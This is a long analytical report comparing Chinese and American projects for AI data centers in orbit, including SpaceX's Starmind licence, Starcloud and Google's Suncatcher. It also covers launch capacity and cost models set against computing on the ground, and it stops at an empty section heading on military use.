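Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology operates Beijing's space computing innovation center, which the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology approved, as Zhang and Li (2026) report in *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation*. An alliance attached to the center has 108 "initial prospective members", including universities and both state and private companies. The word "prospective" suggests that some had not fully joined when the center opened.

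Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* gives the center much more importance, describing a "forced" alliance of chip and satellite companies and attributing the approval to the Chinese government. The confusion may come partly from the word "Beijing", which can mean the national government or the city. A city bureau can offer companies money, offices and introductions, but it cannot unify the whole country's technology sector.

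Even the city of Beijing may not have unified its efforts. On 5 June, Jiang (2026) reported in *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* on a new institute that seems to have ties to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, across the city from Haidian. If the institute and the center are separate, the city gained two space computing hubs in one month.

Chengdu bases its claim on manufacturing. Sichuan province supplies about 30 percent of China's satellite payloads, and its aerospace industry was worth about 50 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push* (2026). ADA Space's revenue that year was 1.4 percent of that amount, and little more than a third of the company's revenue came from satellites. Computing satellites are therefore still a very small part of Chengdu's large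 space industry.

The state-backed Zhejiang Lab leads the work in Zhejiang. Its director, Wang Jian, told Global Times that the lab would deploy more than 50 computing satellites in 2026 together with satellite companies, but by early December it had added two. The lab neither makes nor owns satellites, so it can do little to speed up the partners that build them. Its first partner, ADA Space, now has its own constellation to build.

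Shanghai has experience running a large constellation through Shanghai Yuanxin, a company it helps to control. The state-controlled operator is building Thousand Sails, an internet network of more than 15,000 planned satellites. By March 2026 it had launched 108 of them, less than 1 percent, according to The Wire China.

### How coordinated is it?

In *The Final Frontier* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes Chinese commercial space as a "state-orchestrated startup ecosystem". It expects the government to build up national champions that can challenge American companies at much lower prices. The phrase is largely accurate about funding, since state banks, city funds and state-owned customers are involved in almost every project.

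The projects look much less coordinated. ADA Space, BUPT and Orbital Chenguang each opened a computing service in orbit between March and November 2026. CCPIT calls ADA Space's service a world first, and Global Times says the same of BUPT's. All three are looking for customers in a market that has very few. A single planner would have had little reason to set up three services before one of them was busy.

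ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab have also become less closely linked since their shared first launch. Meanwhile, the number of organizations meant to bring the sector together keeps growing, with a national committee in place by the spring and a Beijing alliance by the end of June.

The central government may intend some of the overlap, or at least welcome it. Chinese provinces and cities backed many competing solar panel and electric car companies. Most failed or stayed small, at considerable public cost, and a few became the largest in the world. Orbital computing could develop the same way, with the central government setting a direction, local governments paying for rival projects, and the planning agency later deciding which constellations may grow. The approval of only 60 satellites for ADA Space would fit this pattern well.

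Guowang, China's single national internet constellation, is a more centralized effort. In 2021 the central government created a state-owned company, China Satellite Network Group, to build it. No company has a comparable mandate for computing satellites. If the government created such a company, or told the existing projects to merge, the case for a coordinated national drive would be much stronger.

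But central control would not guarantee speed. MERICS finds that China's state-led internet constellations are behind schedule despite strong political support. They are late even though Starlink has already shown that people will buy satellite internet.

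## The American projects

SpaceX, which runs Starlink, has the largest plan for data centers in orbit. The Secure World Foundation, a group that works on keeping space usable, lists nine companies with such plans. Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that five of them are American. Starcloud and Google have each launched one satellite with AI chips. SpaceX and Blue Origin have launched none, but together they have asked the FCC for permission to operate more than a million.

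### A license for a million satellites

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to operate up to one million computing satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. Some would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would need batteries to keep computing in the Earth's shadow.

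In its application, SpaceX calls the system a first step toward a civilization that can use all of the Sun's power. The company later said its first model would use an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. At that rate, a million satellites would use 120 gigawatts, about six times the average power of all American data centers in 2023, but only one part in 3 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

The satellites would exchange data by laser with each other and with Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground. The FCC licenses radio transmissions, not lasers, so SpaceX needed its permission only for a backup radio link. On 25 November the FCC approved part of the plan, now called Starmind, and deferred the rest. The approved orbits lie between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), so the deferred part presumably includes higher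 orbits. SpaceX also got only half of the radio band it wanted for sending signals to the ground, and it may not interfere with other users or demand protection from their interference.

The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within nine, and to post a bond that it forfeits if it misses those deadlines. These rules stop companies from reserving frequencies for constellations they never build. SpaceX asked for an exemption from both the deadlines and the bond. Its case was reasonable, because an operator without protection from interference does not keep others off its frequencies, though a million satellites would still take up a lot of room in orbit. The FCC still set deadlines, but they were generous.

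| Deadline | Satellites required | Average launched per day since the previous deadline, at the minimum pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

SpaceX could spread the launches more evenly by starting early. If it began in late 2027, it would need to launch about 34 satellites a day, or 12,500 a year, to reach 100,000 in time. That yearly total is more than the just over 11,000 satellites it has in orbit today, and it would also have to replace satellites that wear out.

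The authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Under the FCC's usual rules, an operator that misses a deadline keeps its permission for the satellites it has already launched and loses the rest, so the million is best read as an upper limit. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation. That should make Starmind easier to follow than Star Compute, for which most figures come from company announcements.

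### One server rack in orbit

Musk presented the first Starmind satellite, AI1, in June 2026. It is 20 meters tall and 70 meters wide when unfolded, slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8, and would orbit at an altitude of about 600 kilometers. Its computer would use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot (2026) describes it as essentially one AI server rack with solar panels, radiators and everything else it needs to survive in space.

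The rack Musk used for comparison is Nvidia's GB300, which draws about 140 kilowatts. Nvidia rates it at 720 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, more than 22 times Libra's nominal speed and 14 times that of all ADA Space's satellites combined. At 30 percent of its rated speed, a GB300 on one AI1 could repeat Alibaba's training of Qwen3-32B in about a year, compared with 23 years for Libra. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one AI1 about 15 years. A group of 100 could finish it in less than two months if the links between them were fast enough. About 1,500 AI1s would match the computing power ADA Space plans for all 2,800 of its satellites. SpaceX has designed AI1 to take chips from any supplier, so the first to fly may carry something other than a GB300.

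AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiators, cooled by pumped liquid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. They would have to shed about 1,090 watts per square meter on average and 1,360 at peak. If both faces radiate, the radiators would run at about 56 °C on average and 74 °C at peak, allowing for the heat they absorb from the Earth and the Sun.

Those temperatures are possible, but they leave little margin. If the chips run 30 degrees hotter than the panels, they would average 86 °C and exceed 100 °C at peak, which is too hot for most chips. SpaceX would have to reduce that difference or keep the peaks short. The extra 30 kilowatts at peak would warm a two-ton satellite by about one degree a minute, so a ten-minute peak would do little harm.

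The weight is harder to believe. *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the project, gives a figure of 70 kilowatts per ton but no total weight. That implies a weight of 1.7 to 2.1 tons, depending on whether SpaceX used the average or peak power. The 70 kilowatts per ton is nearly twice what NSDPI assumes for an orbital data center and almost five times what Chenguang-1 achieves.

A rack of this type weighs about 1.4 tons on the ground. Radiators that shed 150 kilowatts would add at least 420 kilograms, at the best ratio in Forethought's estimate. That would leave roughly 300 kilograms of a 2.1-ton satellite for some 700 square meters of solar panels, the body, the thrusters and the lasers. SpaceX can remove a lot of steel and copper from the rack because nobody will service it, but 70 kilowatts per ton still looks like a target, or a figure that leaves out part of the satellite.

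SpaceX also says its satellites would cut the power needed for cooling by a factor of ten. This is plausible, but the saving would be small. Google's data centers on the ground use about 9 percent more power than the computers inside them, including cooling and all other overheads, so an operator as efficient as Google would save less than a tenth of its electricity by moving to orbit.

SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to produce thousands of these satellites, starting "as soon as late 2027". No AI1 has flown yet. If the company launches one around late 2027, it will meet the FCC's first deadline almost six years early.

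### Proven and unproven technology

To raise money for these plans, SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a target valuation of about $1.75 trillion. In its S-1 registration document, the company warned that orbital AI computing would rely on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability", although the Starmind web page describes the satellites as using "proven technology". In January, Musk had told an audience in Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer" and could happen within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

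These statements conflict less than they seem to. American law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so protects them if shareholders later sue, as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) points out. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. Starlink satellites have proven the solar panels, lasers and radiators, but no one has shown that an AI server in orbit can earn back its cost, and the web page does not claim that anyone has.

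The more useful warnings are about specific things SpaceX does not yet have. It acknowledges that it needs Starship, its very large reusable rocket, to launch heavy satellites in these numbers. At the minimum pace for 2038 to 2040, it would launch 1,200 to 1,500 tons of AI1s a day, or 12 to 15 Starships if each carries 100 tons. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX also warns in the S-1 that it can't currently secure enough chips. It plans to make its own with the carmaker Tesla in a factory called Terafab, but neither company has run a chip factory.

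Outside shareholders will have little say in how long SpaceX keeps trying. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its S-1 filing, Musk's special class of shares lets him elect a majority of the board. This makes the company more likely to continue through years of losses, which could help the project or waste a great deal of money.

For now, SpaceX is expanding much faster on the ground. Musk said in the autumn that it could add about 10 gigawatts of AI computing on the ground in 2027, EconoTimes reports. Matching that in orbit would take about 83,000 AI1s. SpaceX also has a computing agreement with Google worth $920 million a month, presumably for ground data centers, since SpaceX has no others. SpaceX shares rose only 1.3 percent on the day of the FCC's approval.

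### Starcloud and the works of Shakespeare

Starcloud, a startup founded in 2024, put a data center chip into orbit before any of the larger companies. Its satellite, Starcloud-1, weighs about 60 kilograms and carries one Nvidia H100, a model that was the standard chip for training large language models on the ground.

Besides running Google's Gemma, the satellite trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Starcloud used NanoGPT, a short open-source program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote for teaching and experiments. With NanoGPT's standard Shakespeare settings, the model has about 10 million parameters and trains in about three minutes on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. By the usual rule of thumb, this training takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations.

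If Starcloud used those settings, Libra's 45-minute run could have done about 5,000 times as much computation as Starcloud's. But Starcloud trained its model from scratch, while Qwen3-32B had already received almost all of its training on the ground. Neither run produced a model that anyone needed to train in space. Starcloud's run mainly showed that an ordinary data center chip could survive a launch and then do the kind of calculation it was built for.

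Starcloud's long-term plan is to build a 5-gigawatt data center, which would draw about seven million times as much power as that one chip. Its solar panels and radiators would be about four kilometers long and four wide. The panels would have to supply more than 310 watts per square meter for computing, compared with about 180 in Turyshev's calculation. Starcloud's figure is close to what good solar cells produce when new and facing the Sun directly, so it leaves almost no margin for aging, gaps between the cells or losses in the wiring.

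Starcloud has since asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 88,000 satellites. It also planned to launch a second satellite in 2026, with several chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell type. In May 2026 it arranged to use SpaceX's Starlink laser links, according to Carroll, who edits the trade publication Converge! Network Digest. This makes sense for a small company, because its satellites could then communicate with the ground at almost any time. But Starcloud would depend on a competitor that is also the most obvious company to launch its satellites.

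### Google's close-flying satellites

Google's Project Suncatcher would divide a data center among many small satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues propose a cluster of 81, flying at an altitude of 650 kilometers. The distance between neighboring satellites would vary continually between about 100 and 200 meters.

A laser beam widens by only about 4 millimeters over 200 meters, so a telescope 10 centimeters across catches nearly all of the light, compared with about one part in 160,000 over 2,000 kilometers. With more light, Google could use the fast optical equipment that already connects computers in its data centers. According to the paper, sending many colors of light at once over several parallel beams should raise the speed from the 1.6 terabits per second of Google's ground test to tens of terabits. Nobody has yet tried this between two moving satellites.

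Keeping the satellites close together takes little fuel because gravity produces most of their relative motion. If one satellite follows a circular orbit and another follows a very slightly oval orbit with the same period, the second is sometimes a little higher and slower, and sometimes a little lower and faster. Seen from the first, it moves once per orbit around an ellipse twice as long in the direction of flight as it is high. If the ellipse reaches one kilometer ahead and behind, the satellite never moves faster than about one meter per second relative to the center, a slow walking pace. The designers can place all 81 satellites on such ellipses without collisions.

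Small errors add up, however. A satellite whose orbit is on average one meter too high takes slightly longer to go around, so it falls behind by about 9 meters per orbit. In a day it falls behind by 140 meters, which is the distance to its neighbor. The Earth's bulge at the equator and the thin air at that altitude also pull satellites out of place. Google's simulations suggest that modest corrections would be enough, but each satellite would have to make them reliably for years. If one lost control, the others would have to move out of its way, and a collision could scatter debris through the cluster.

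In 2025 Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet, a company that operates imaging satellites. One launched in October 2026, ahead of that deadline. But a single satellite can't test laser links between satellites or flying in close formation, the two ideas that set Suncatcher apart from the other projects. The evidence for both still comes from laboratory tests and simulations.

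### Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites

Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, asked the FCC in March 2026 to approve Project Sunrise, a constellation of up to 51,600 computing satellites in sun-synchronous orbits. The satellites would send most of their data through TeraWave, a communications network that Blue Origin also plans to build. If every satellite had as much power as AI1, the constellation would provide about 6 gigawatts of computing, a twentieth of what SpaceX proposes.

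The FCC has approved only SpaceX's application so far and is still reviewing the others. Kuiper Systems, the satellite internet subsidiary of Amazon, which Bezos also founded, was one of the companies that objected to SpaceX's application. The opponents' concerns included debris and collisions. The objection may well be justified, but 51,600 more satellites in similar orbits would add to the same problem.

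Project Sunrise is the hardest of the American projects to judge because it has no satellite in orbit and much less is publicly known about its design than about AI1's. Blue Origin does have an advantage over Starcloud and Google because it has its own large rocket, New Glenn.

Starcloud and Google both do business with SpaceX, so Tom's Hardware overstates the isolation of the American companies when it contrasts the Beijing alliance with SpaceX and Blue Origin, which it describes as working alone. It also overstates how united the Chinese companies are.

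### Who is ahead?

China in Space said in a headline that Chinese companies are quietly leading in orbital AI computing. When FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced the approval of Starmind, he said that it and its competitors would extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The table shows what each side had launched by early December 2026, including satellites that may since have come down. It gives computing power for 8-bit numbers where possible.

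| Project | Satellites launched | Computing launched | Largest model run | Largest model trained | Next dated milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Space (Star Compute) | 20 | Nearly 50 P | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, already trained on the ground | 60 approved satellites built by about autumn 2027 |
| Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | 14, including 12 of ADA Space's 20 | 5 P, plus two newer satellites | 8 billion parameters | None announced | About 100 satellites by 2027 |
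| Orbital Chenguang | 1 | About 12.5 P (25 P with 4-bit numbers) | Two general models, sizes not published | Some training, details not published | 1,000 POPS by the end of 2027 |
| BUPT (Tiansuan) | 16 | Not published | Large models, sizes not published | None announced | None |
| Starcloud | 1 | About 4 P | Gemma | Small NanoGPT model, from nothing | Second satellite, planned for 2026 |
| Google (Suncatcher) | 1 | About 7 P if the four chips are Trillium | Gemma | None announced | Second prototype, planned by early 2027 |
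| SpaceX (Starmind) | 0 | 0 | None | None | First satellites as soon as late 2027 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 0 | 0 | None | None | None |

By these figures, China clearly leads in operating hardware. Its four projects have launched 39 satellites with about 62 P of known computing power, while the American projects have launched two with 11 P. Google's prototype can run only one of its four chips at a time. China has also run the largest model of known size.

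But Libra's nominal 32 P makes up more than half of the Chinese total. Without it, China's lead in computing power falls from nearly six times to less than three. The satellite count also depends on definitions. Some American imaging satellites, such as Planet's Pelicans, carry small Nvidia computers similar to those Group 01 seems to use, but Planet sells pictures and doesn't call its satellites a computing constellation. If the comparison included laser links, SpaceX would be far ahead, with thousands of linked satellites against the six that Zhejiang Lab has connected.

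The United States leads in chips, but that lead is hardly visible in orbit, where Libra is probably more powerful than either American satellite. Libra's chips are unnamed. If they are Nvidia's, the most powerful Chinese satellite would be evidence of the American lead. Chinese processors have also flown, but no published results allow a fair comparison with an H100.

The American lead in launch is much clearer, though most of it belongs to SpaceX, which has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit. ADA Space has to buy room on other companies' rockets. Starcloud and Google also have to buy launches, so they benefit from SpaceX's lead only as long as SpaceX, their competitor, sells to them at a good price.

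China's lead in hardware could disappear quickly. One AI1 with a GB300 rack would have more than eleven times the known computing power of all the Chinese satellites in the table combined. ADA Space has about 35 satellites left to build under its current approval. If each were as powerful as Libra, together they would have the computing power of about one and a half AI1s.

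## Rockets and cost: can orbital computing compete with the ground?

China plans to launch far more satellites than its rockets can carry. Launch is also the largest single cost of an orbital data center at today's prices. Cheaper rockets would help with both problems, but the satellites are so expensive that even free launches would not make an orbital data center competitive today.

### LandSpace's two rockets

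A Zhuque-2E, the type of rocket that launched ADA Space's eight satellites, failed after takeoff in August 2025. Ling reports in *Did Zhuque-2E launch failure deal a blow to China’s internet satellite projects?* that it was probably carrying four experimental satellites for Guowang, the national internet constellation. A day earlier, LandSpace had become the preferred bidder to launch satellites for Thousand Sails, Shanghai's rival network.

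The improved Zhuque-2 rocket returned to flight in May 2026. By autumn, LandSpace could launch two 29 days apart, and the October flight was the tenth in the Zhuque-2 series, according to CNR's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026). SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025, or about ten every three weeks.

Customers whose satellites are too small to fill a rocket can share one. LandSpace agrees with each customer on how to attach the satellite and tests the fit on the ground. Customers don't have to wait for their own rocket, but they must all accept roughly the same orbit, and one late satellite can delay the rest.

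Sharing a rocket also costs more per kilogram. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) gives a rideshare price of about $7,000 per kilogram beyond a 50-kilogram base package. Launching a 400-kilogram satellite would cost about $2.5 million plus the base package, still far less than the $74 million list price of a whole Falcon 9.

LandSpace's larger rocket, the Zhuque-3, can carry more than 20 tons to low Earth orbit, compared with six for the Zhuque-2E. Its nine-engine first stage is designed to land so that the company can reuse it. The first landing attempt, in December 2025, failed. On 19 August 2026 the second Zhuque-3 put a satellite into orbit, and its first stage landed on its legs in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). This was China's first recovery on land, but a ship had already caught the first stage of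 a state-built Long March-10B in a net on 10 July.

The Zhuque-3 stage later fell over, apparently because a fire after the landing had weakened one leg, according to Space Daily's *China’s LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August* (2026). A landing saves money only if the company can fly the stage again at a reasonable cost. LandSpace had planned to do that by the end of 2026, according to *A Match Made Under Heaven*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, but this now looks unlikely.

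### Thirty-eight thousand satellites and not enough rockets

Three Chinese internet constellations, Guowang, Thousand Sails and Honghu, are planned to total about 38,000 satellites. They had 246 in orbit by the end of 2025, according to CSIS. China launched 371 payloads of all kinds that year, compared with 3,720 for the United States. At China's 2025 rate, the three constellations would take about a century to complete, even if Chinese rockets carried nothing else. The computing constellations of ADA Space, Zhejiang Lab and String of Space would add 4,800 satellites.

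LandSpace wants the Zhuque-3 to be capable of 20 launches a year by 2027. At 20 tons per flight, it could carry 400 tons a year, or about 1,000 satellites of 400 kilograms each. That would be a large improvement on 2025, but launching the internet constellations alone would still take most of four decades. To go faster, China needs several reusable rockets that fly often.

### What a kilogram costs

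Published launch prices are hard to compare because they measure different things, as Brown (2026) points out in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* about the usual figures for the Space Shuttle, Falcon 9 and Starship. For example, SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 works out to $3,360 per kilogram if the customer fills all 22 tons. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the cost at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, which is presumably closer to what SpaceX spends when it launches its own satellites. If so, SpaceX can put a computing satellite into orbit for about half of what Starcloud or Google would pay SpaceX to launch one.

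| Launch | Dollars per kilogram | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 55,000 | Historical cost |
| Small satellite on a shared rocket | 7,000 | Price in 2026, beyond the base package |
| Chinese rockets today | 5,900 | A rocket designer's estimate (40,000 yuan) |
| Falcon 9 | 3,360 | List price for a full rocket |
| Next Chinese reusable rockets | 3,000 | Near-term target (20,000 yuan) |
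| Falcon 9 | 1,400 to 1,800 | Estimated cost |
| Starship | 50 to 250 | Projections |

Yicai Global reported the Chinese target for launch prices. Meeting it would halve the current Chinese price but only bring it close to what Falcon 9 customers already pay.

Starship's figures are all forecasts. According to Brown, a price below $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX reusing both stages, flying often and filling each rocket. Yicai Global reports that several institutions think launch prices must fall to about $200 per kilogram before computing in space can become a broad business, and that many expect prices to reach that level between 2030 and 2035.

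### A cost model for one kilowatt

One kilowatt of computing uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity over five years, which costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing and launch costs $1,500 per kilogram, putting that kilowatt into orbit costs $30,000, more than eight times as much as the electricity.

This first estimate leaves out the satellite's own price and the building that a computer needs on the ground. A fuller comparison is:

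cost in orbit = (kilograms per kilowatt × launch price per kilogram) + satellite hardware per kilowatt

cost on the ground = share of the building and its cooling + electricity

Neither side includes the chips, which cost about the same in both places.

Turyshev calculates a weight of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, and 40 is a reasonable value in that range. NSDPI uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip that assumes the hardware costs $22,000 per kilowatt, based on a Starlink satellite. If launch costs $1,500 per kilogram, the total is 40 × $1,500 + $22,000 = $82,000 per kilowatt.

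On the ground, a building costs about $12,500 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, according to figures from Nishball and colleagues, so five years' use comes to $4,200. They assume that electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that computers draw 80 percent of their full power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 35 percent to that. Five years of electricity then costs $4,100. The ground total is about $8,300 per kilowatt, a tenth of the cost in orbit.

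The break-even launch price is the one at which the two totals are equal:

break-even price = (cost on the ground − satellite hardware) ÷ kilograms per kilowatt

With these inputs, the break-even launch price is (8,300 − 22,000) ÷ 40, or about −$340 per kilogram. Orbit would be more expensive even if SpaceX launched the satellite for free, because the hardware alone costs more than two and a half times as much as five years on the ground.

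| Case | Hardware per kilowatt | Kilograms per kilowatt | Life | Cost on the ground | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's inputs | $22,000 | 40 | 5 years | $8,300 | None |
| Cheaper hardware | $10,000 | 40 | 5 years | $8,300 | None |
| Cheaper hardware, longer life | $10,000 | 40 | 10 years | $16,600 | $165 |
| Cheaper and lighter hardware, longer life | $10,000 | 20 | 10 years | $16,600 | $330 |

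McCalip uses the figure of $10,000 per kilowatt in an optimistic case. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-ton satellite would then cost $250,000, or about 1.7 million yuan. Xue Xiaobu, chairman of a Chinese satellite maker, told Yicai Global that a traditional communications satellite of that weight costs 200 to 300 million yuan. He hopes to cut the price of a satellite to single-digit millions in the long term by borrowing methods from electric car factories. The satellites in ADA Space's order book average 30.5 million yuan each and probably weigh less than a ton.

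China's first tests are still further from breaking even. Chenguang-1, Orbital Chenguang's test satellite, weighs about 67 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40,000 yuan per kilogram, launching it would cost nearly $400,000 per kilowatt. A test satellite doesn't have to be economical, but this shows how much both the weight per kilowatt and the launch price have to fall.

### Chips that nobody can replace

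On Earth, 3 to 6 percent of the AI chips in a data center fail each year in ways that need a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues. They assume a satellite would carry about 20 percent spare chips, compared with up to 5 percent on the ground.

Forethought uses a higher failure rate of 9 percent a year, derived from Meta's experience training its Llama 3 models. At that rate, 38 percent of the chips would have failed after five years, leaving the solar panels and radiators that served them unused. Forethought estimates that operators would have to launch roughly 38 percent more of everything except chips to compensate.

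Whole satellites fail too. Turyshev calculates that losing 10 percent of them each year raises the cost of each unit of computing delivered over five years by 27 percent, and losing 20 percent each year raises it by 58 percent.

Chips that survive in orbit still become outdated. Suppose chips on the ground improve by 20 percent a year for the same power, a little slower than Nvidia's recent servers have. By Turyshev's formula, that improvement and losses of 10 percent a year would together nearly double the effective cost in orbit. Chips on the ground age just as fast, but their operator can put new ones into the same building. A satellite's panels and radiators can only serve the chips they were launched with, unless a robot can replace those chips.

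*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), also by Turyshev, considers such replacements, assuming that the satellite's body lasts 10 to 15 years and new computers arrive every three to five. This would make the ten-year life in the table above more realistic, but it would save little money. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports Turyshev's estimate that sending up only new computer modules would cut the cargo by 43 percent but the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because chips and memory account for so much of the cost. Replacing only the AI chips would be worse, since the old memory and network would slow them down.

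### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of when orbital data centers will become competitive range from a few years from now to about 2040. They differ mainly in their assumptions about Starship and about satellites that nobody has built yet.

| Estimate | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| NSDPI, using McCalip's model | $135.6 billion in orbit, $16.6 billion on the ground, for one gigawatt over five years | Satellites like today's Starlinks, launched at $1,600 per kilogram |
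| Nishball and colleagues | More than four times the ground cost now, equal around 2040 | Steady falls in the cost of launch, panels and radiators |
| Turyshev, April 2026 | Launch and satellite together must cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram | 40 kilograms per kilowatt |
| Turyshev, November 2026, reported by Tomaswick | 19 to 29 percent more than the ground, even with launch at $100 per kilogram | Electricity on the ground stays well below 25 cents |
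| Forethought | Competitive in three to five years, at about $100 per kilogram | Starship becomes as reusable as Falcon 9 |
| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | Launching one gigawatt costs only $2 billion | $200 per kilogram, and 10 kilograms per kilowatt |

The last estimate depends on weight, which Elon Musk puts at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and the current Falcon 9 list price, launching the same gigawatt would cost $134 billion, 67 times as much. Even SpaceX's own design for AI1, its first computing satellite, comes to about 14 kilograms per kilowatt.

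NSDPI's estimate is less pessimistic than it may look. It describes $1,600 per kilogram as the expected price of a fully reusable Starship, but that is close to what other analysts give for Falcon 9 today. It also counts the full cost of the ground data center's building within five years, which overstates the cost of the ground option. More importantly, even at a launch price of $1 per kilogram, the orbital data center costs $58.9 billion, more than three times as much as the one on the ground. In McCalip's model, orbit matches the ground on cost only if the satellites also become much cheaper, lighter and more durable.

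Nishball and colleagues, who include the chips in their comparison, estimate that renting out one Nvidia B300 chip costs its owner $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, before allowing for spares and radiation faults. Power, buildings and other running costs account for only 57 cents of the ground figure, so eliminating them in orbit would reduce the total by at most 24 percent. This limits how much an orbital data center can save by using sunlight, however cheap launches become.

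Higher electricity prices on the ground would make orbital computing more competitive, but probably not enough. In Turyshev's newest analysis, orbit breaks even when power on the ground costs around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tomaswick reports that industrial users pay about 21 cents in California and less than a third of the break-even price in Texas. A company that cannot get a grid connection can build its own gas plant. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that power from such a plant costs about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site with 500,000 AI chips and 21 cents in another case. The 21-cent estimate rises slightly above 25 cents if gas is very expensive or if the plant's investors require a return of 12 percent a year.

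Companies might pay extra for orbit if it let them start sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth $400 to $500 million, or at most $2,500 per kilowatt. In the model above, orbit costs about $74,000 more per kilowatt than the ground. They also argue that AI companies are now short of chips, which satellites also need, rather than places to put them.

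Forethought makes the best case that orbital computing could compete with the ground. It calculates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as the best off-grid solar power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and less than any power source on Earth at $50. An entire data center would need a launch price of about $100 to compete, because its computers and radiators must also be launched and cannot be repaired. If Starship reaches that price and satellites become much lighter, orbital data centers could plausibly compete in the 2030s. But Forethought's forecast depends on one company's rocket, and no Chinese rocket has a published target near $100.

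Cost also depends on the type of work. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* finds inference promising if each job fits on one satellite, but estimates that training a very large model would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, because thousands of satellites would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. That estimate assumes laser links of 100 gigabits per second, so Google's much faster links would lower the cost. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study with funding from the European Space Agency, concludes that data centers in space are technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost.

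Maintaining a one-gigawatt orbital data center would also require launching about 12,000 tons of new computers a year, according to Tomaswick. This would take 10 to 13 Falcon 9 flights a week, about four times the current rate, or 2.3 Starship flights a week. LandSpace's 20 planned Zhuque-3 flights a year could carry about a thirtieth of that mass.

### Why a small computer can pay for itself

The calculation is very different for a company that adds a computer to an imaging satellite. Suppose the computer draws 75 watts, like the small Nvidia boards that Group 01 seems to use. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it needs about 3 kilograms of extra panels, radiators and structure. If the computer itself weighs 2 kilograms, launching all 5 kilograms at the rideshare price costs $35,000.

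The same 75 watts would cost about $620 on the ground for five years, so computing in orbit is more than 50 times as expensive. But $35,000 is less than 1 percent of the average price of a satellite in ADA Space's order book, about $4.4 million. If discarding cloudy pictures lets the satellite send down twice as many useful ones, the owner gets the output of two satellites for little more than the price of one. The benefit is smaller if the satellite already has a fast link or nobody wants to buy the extra pictures.

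Sometimes getting results quickly is worth more than getting many pictures. Xie Hongjun of the rocket company i-Space told Yicai Global that a radar satellite that processes its own data could detect ground movement and warn of a landslide hours earlier than analysts on Earth. A government might pay well for such a warning, although the industry has not agreed on how to charge for computing in orbit. Li Ye, who heads a Shanghai industry association's secretariat, suggests that China extend its vouchers for computing on the ground to cover computing in orbit.

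A satellite launched only to process other satellites' data is harder to justify than putting a small computer on each of them. At ADA Space's average satellite price, plus the current Chinese rate for launching 400 kilograms, it would cost about $1.4 million a year over five years. If 20 satellite owners shared it, each would have to pay about $70,000 a year, twice the one-time cost of launching a small computer. The service makes sense mainly for owners who need models too large for a small computer, or whose satellites are already in orbit without one and have a compatible link.

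## Military use, orbital rights and chip controls

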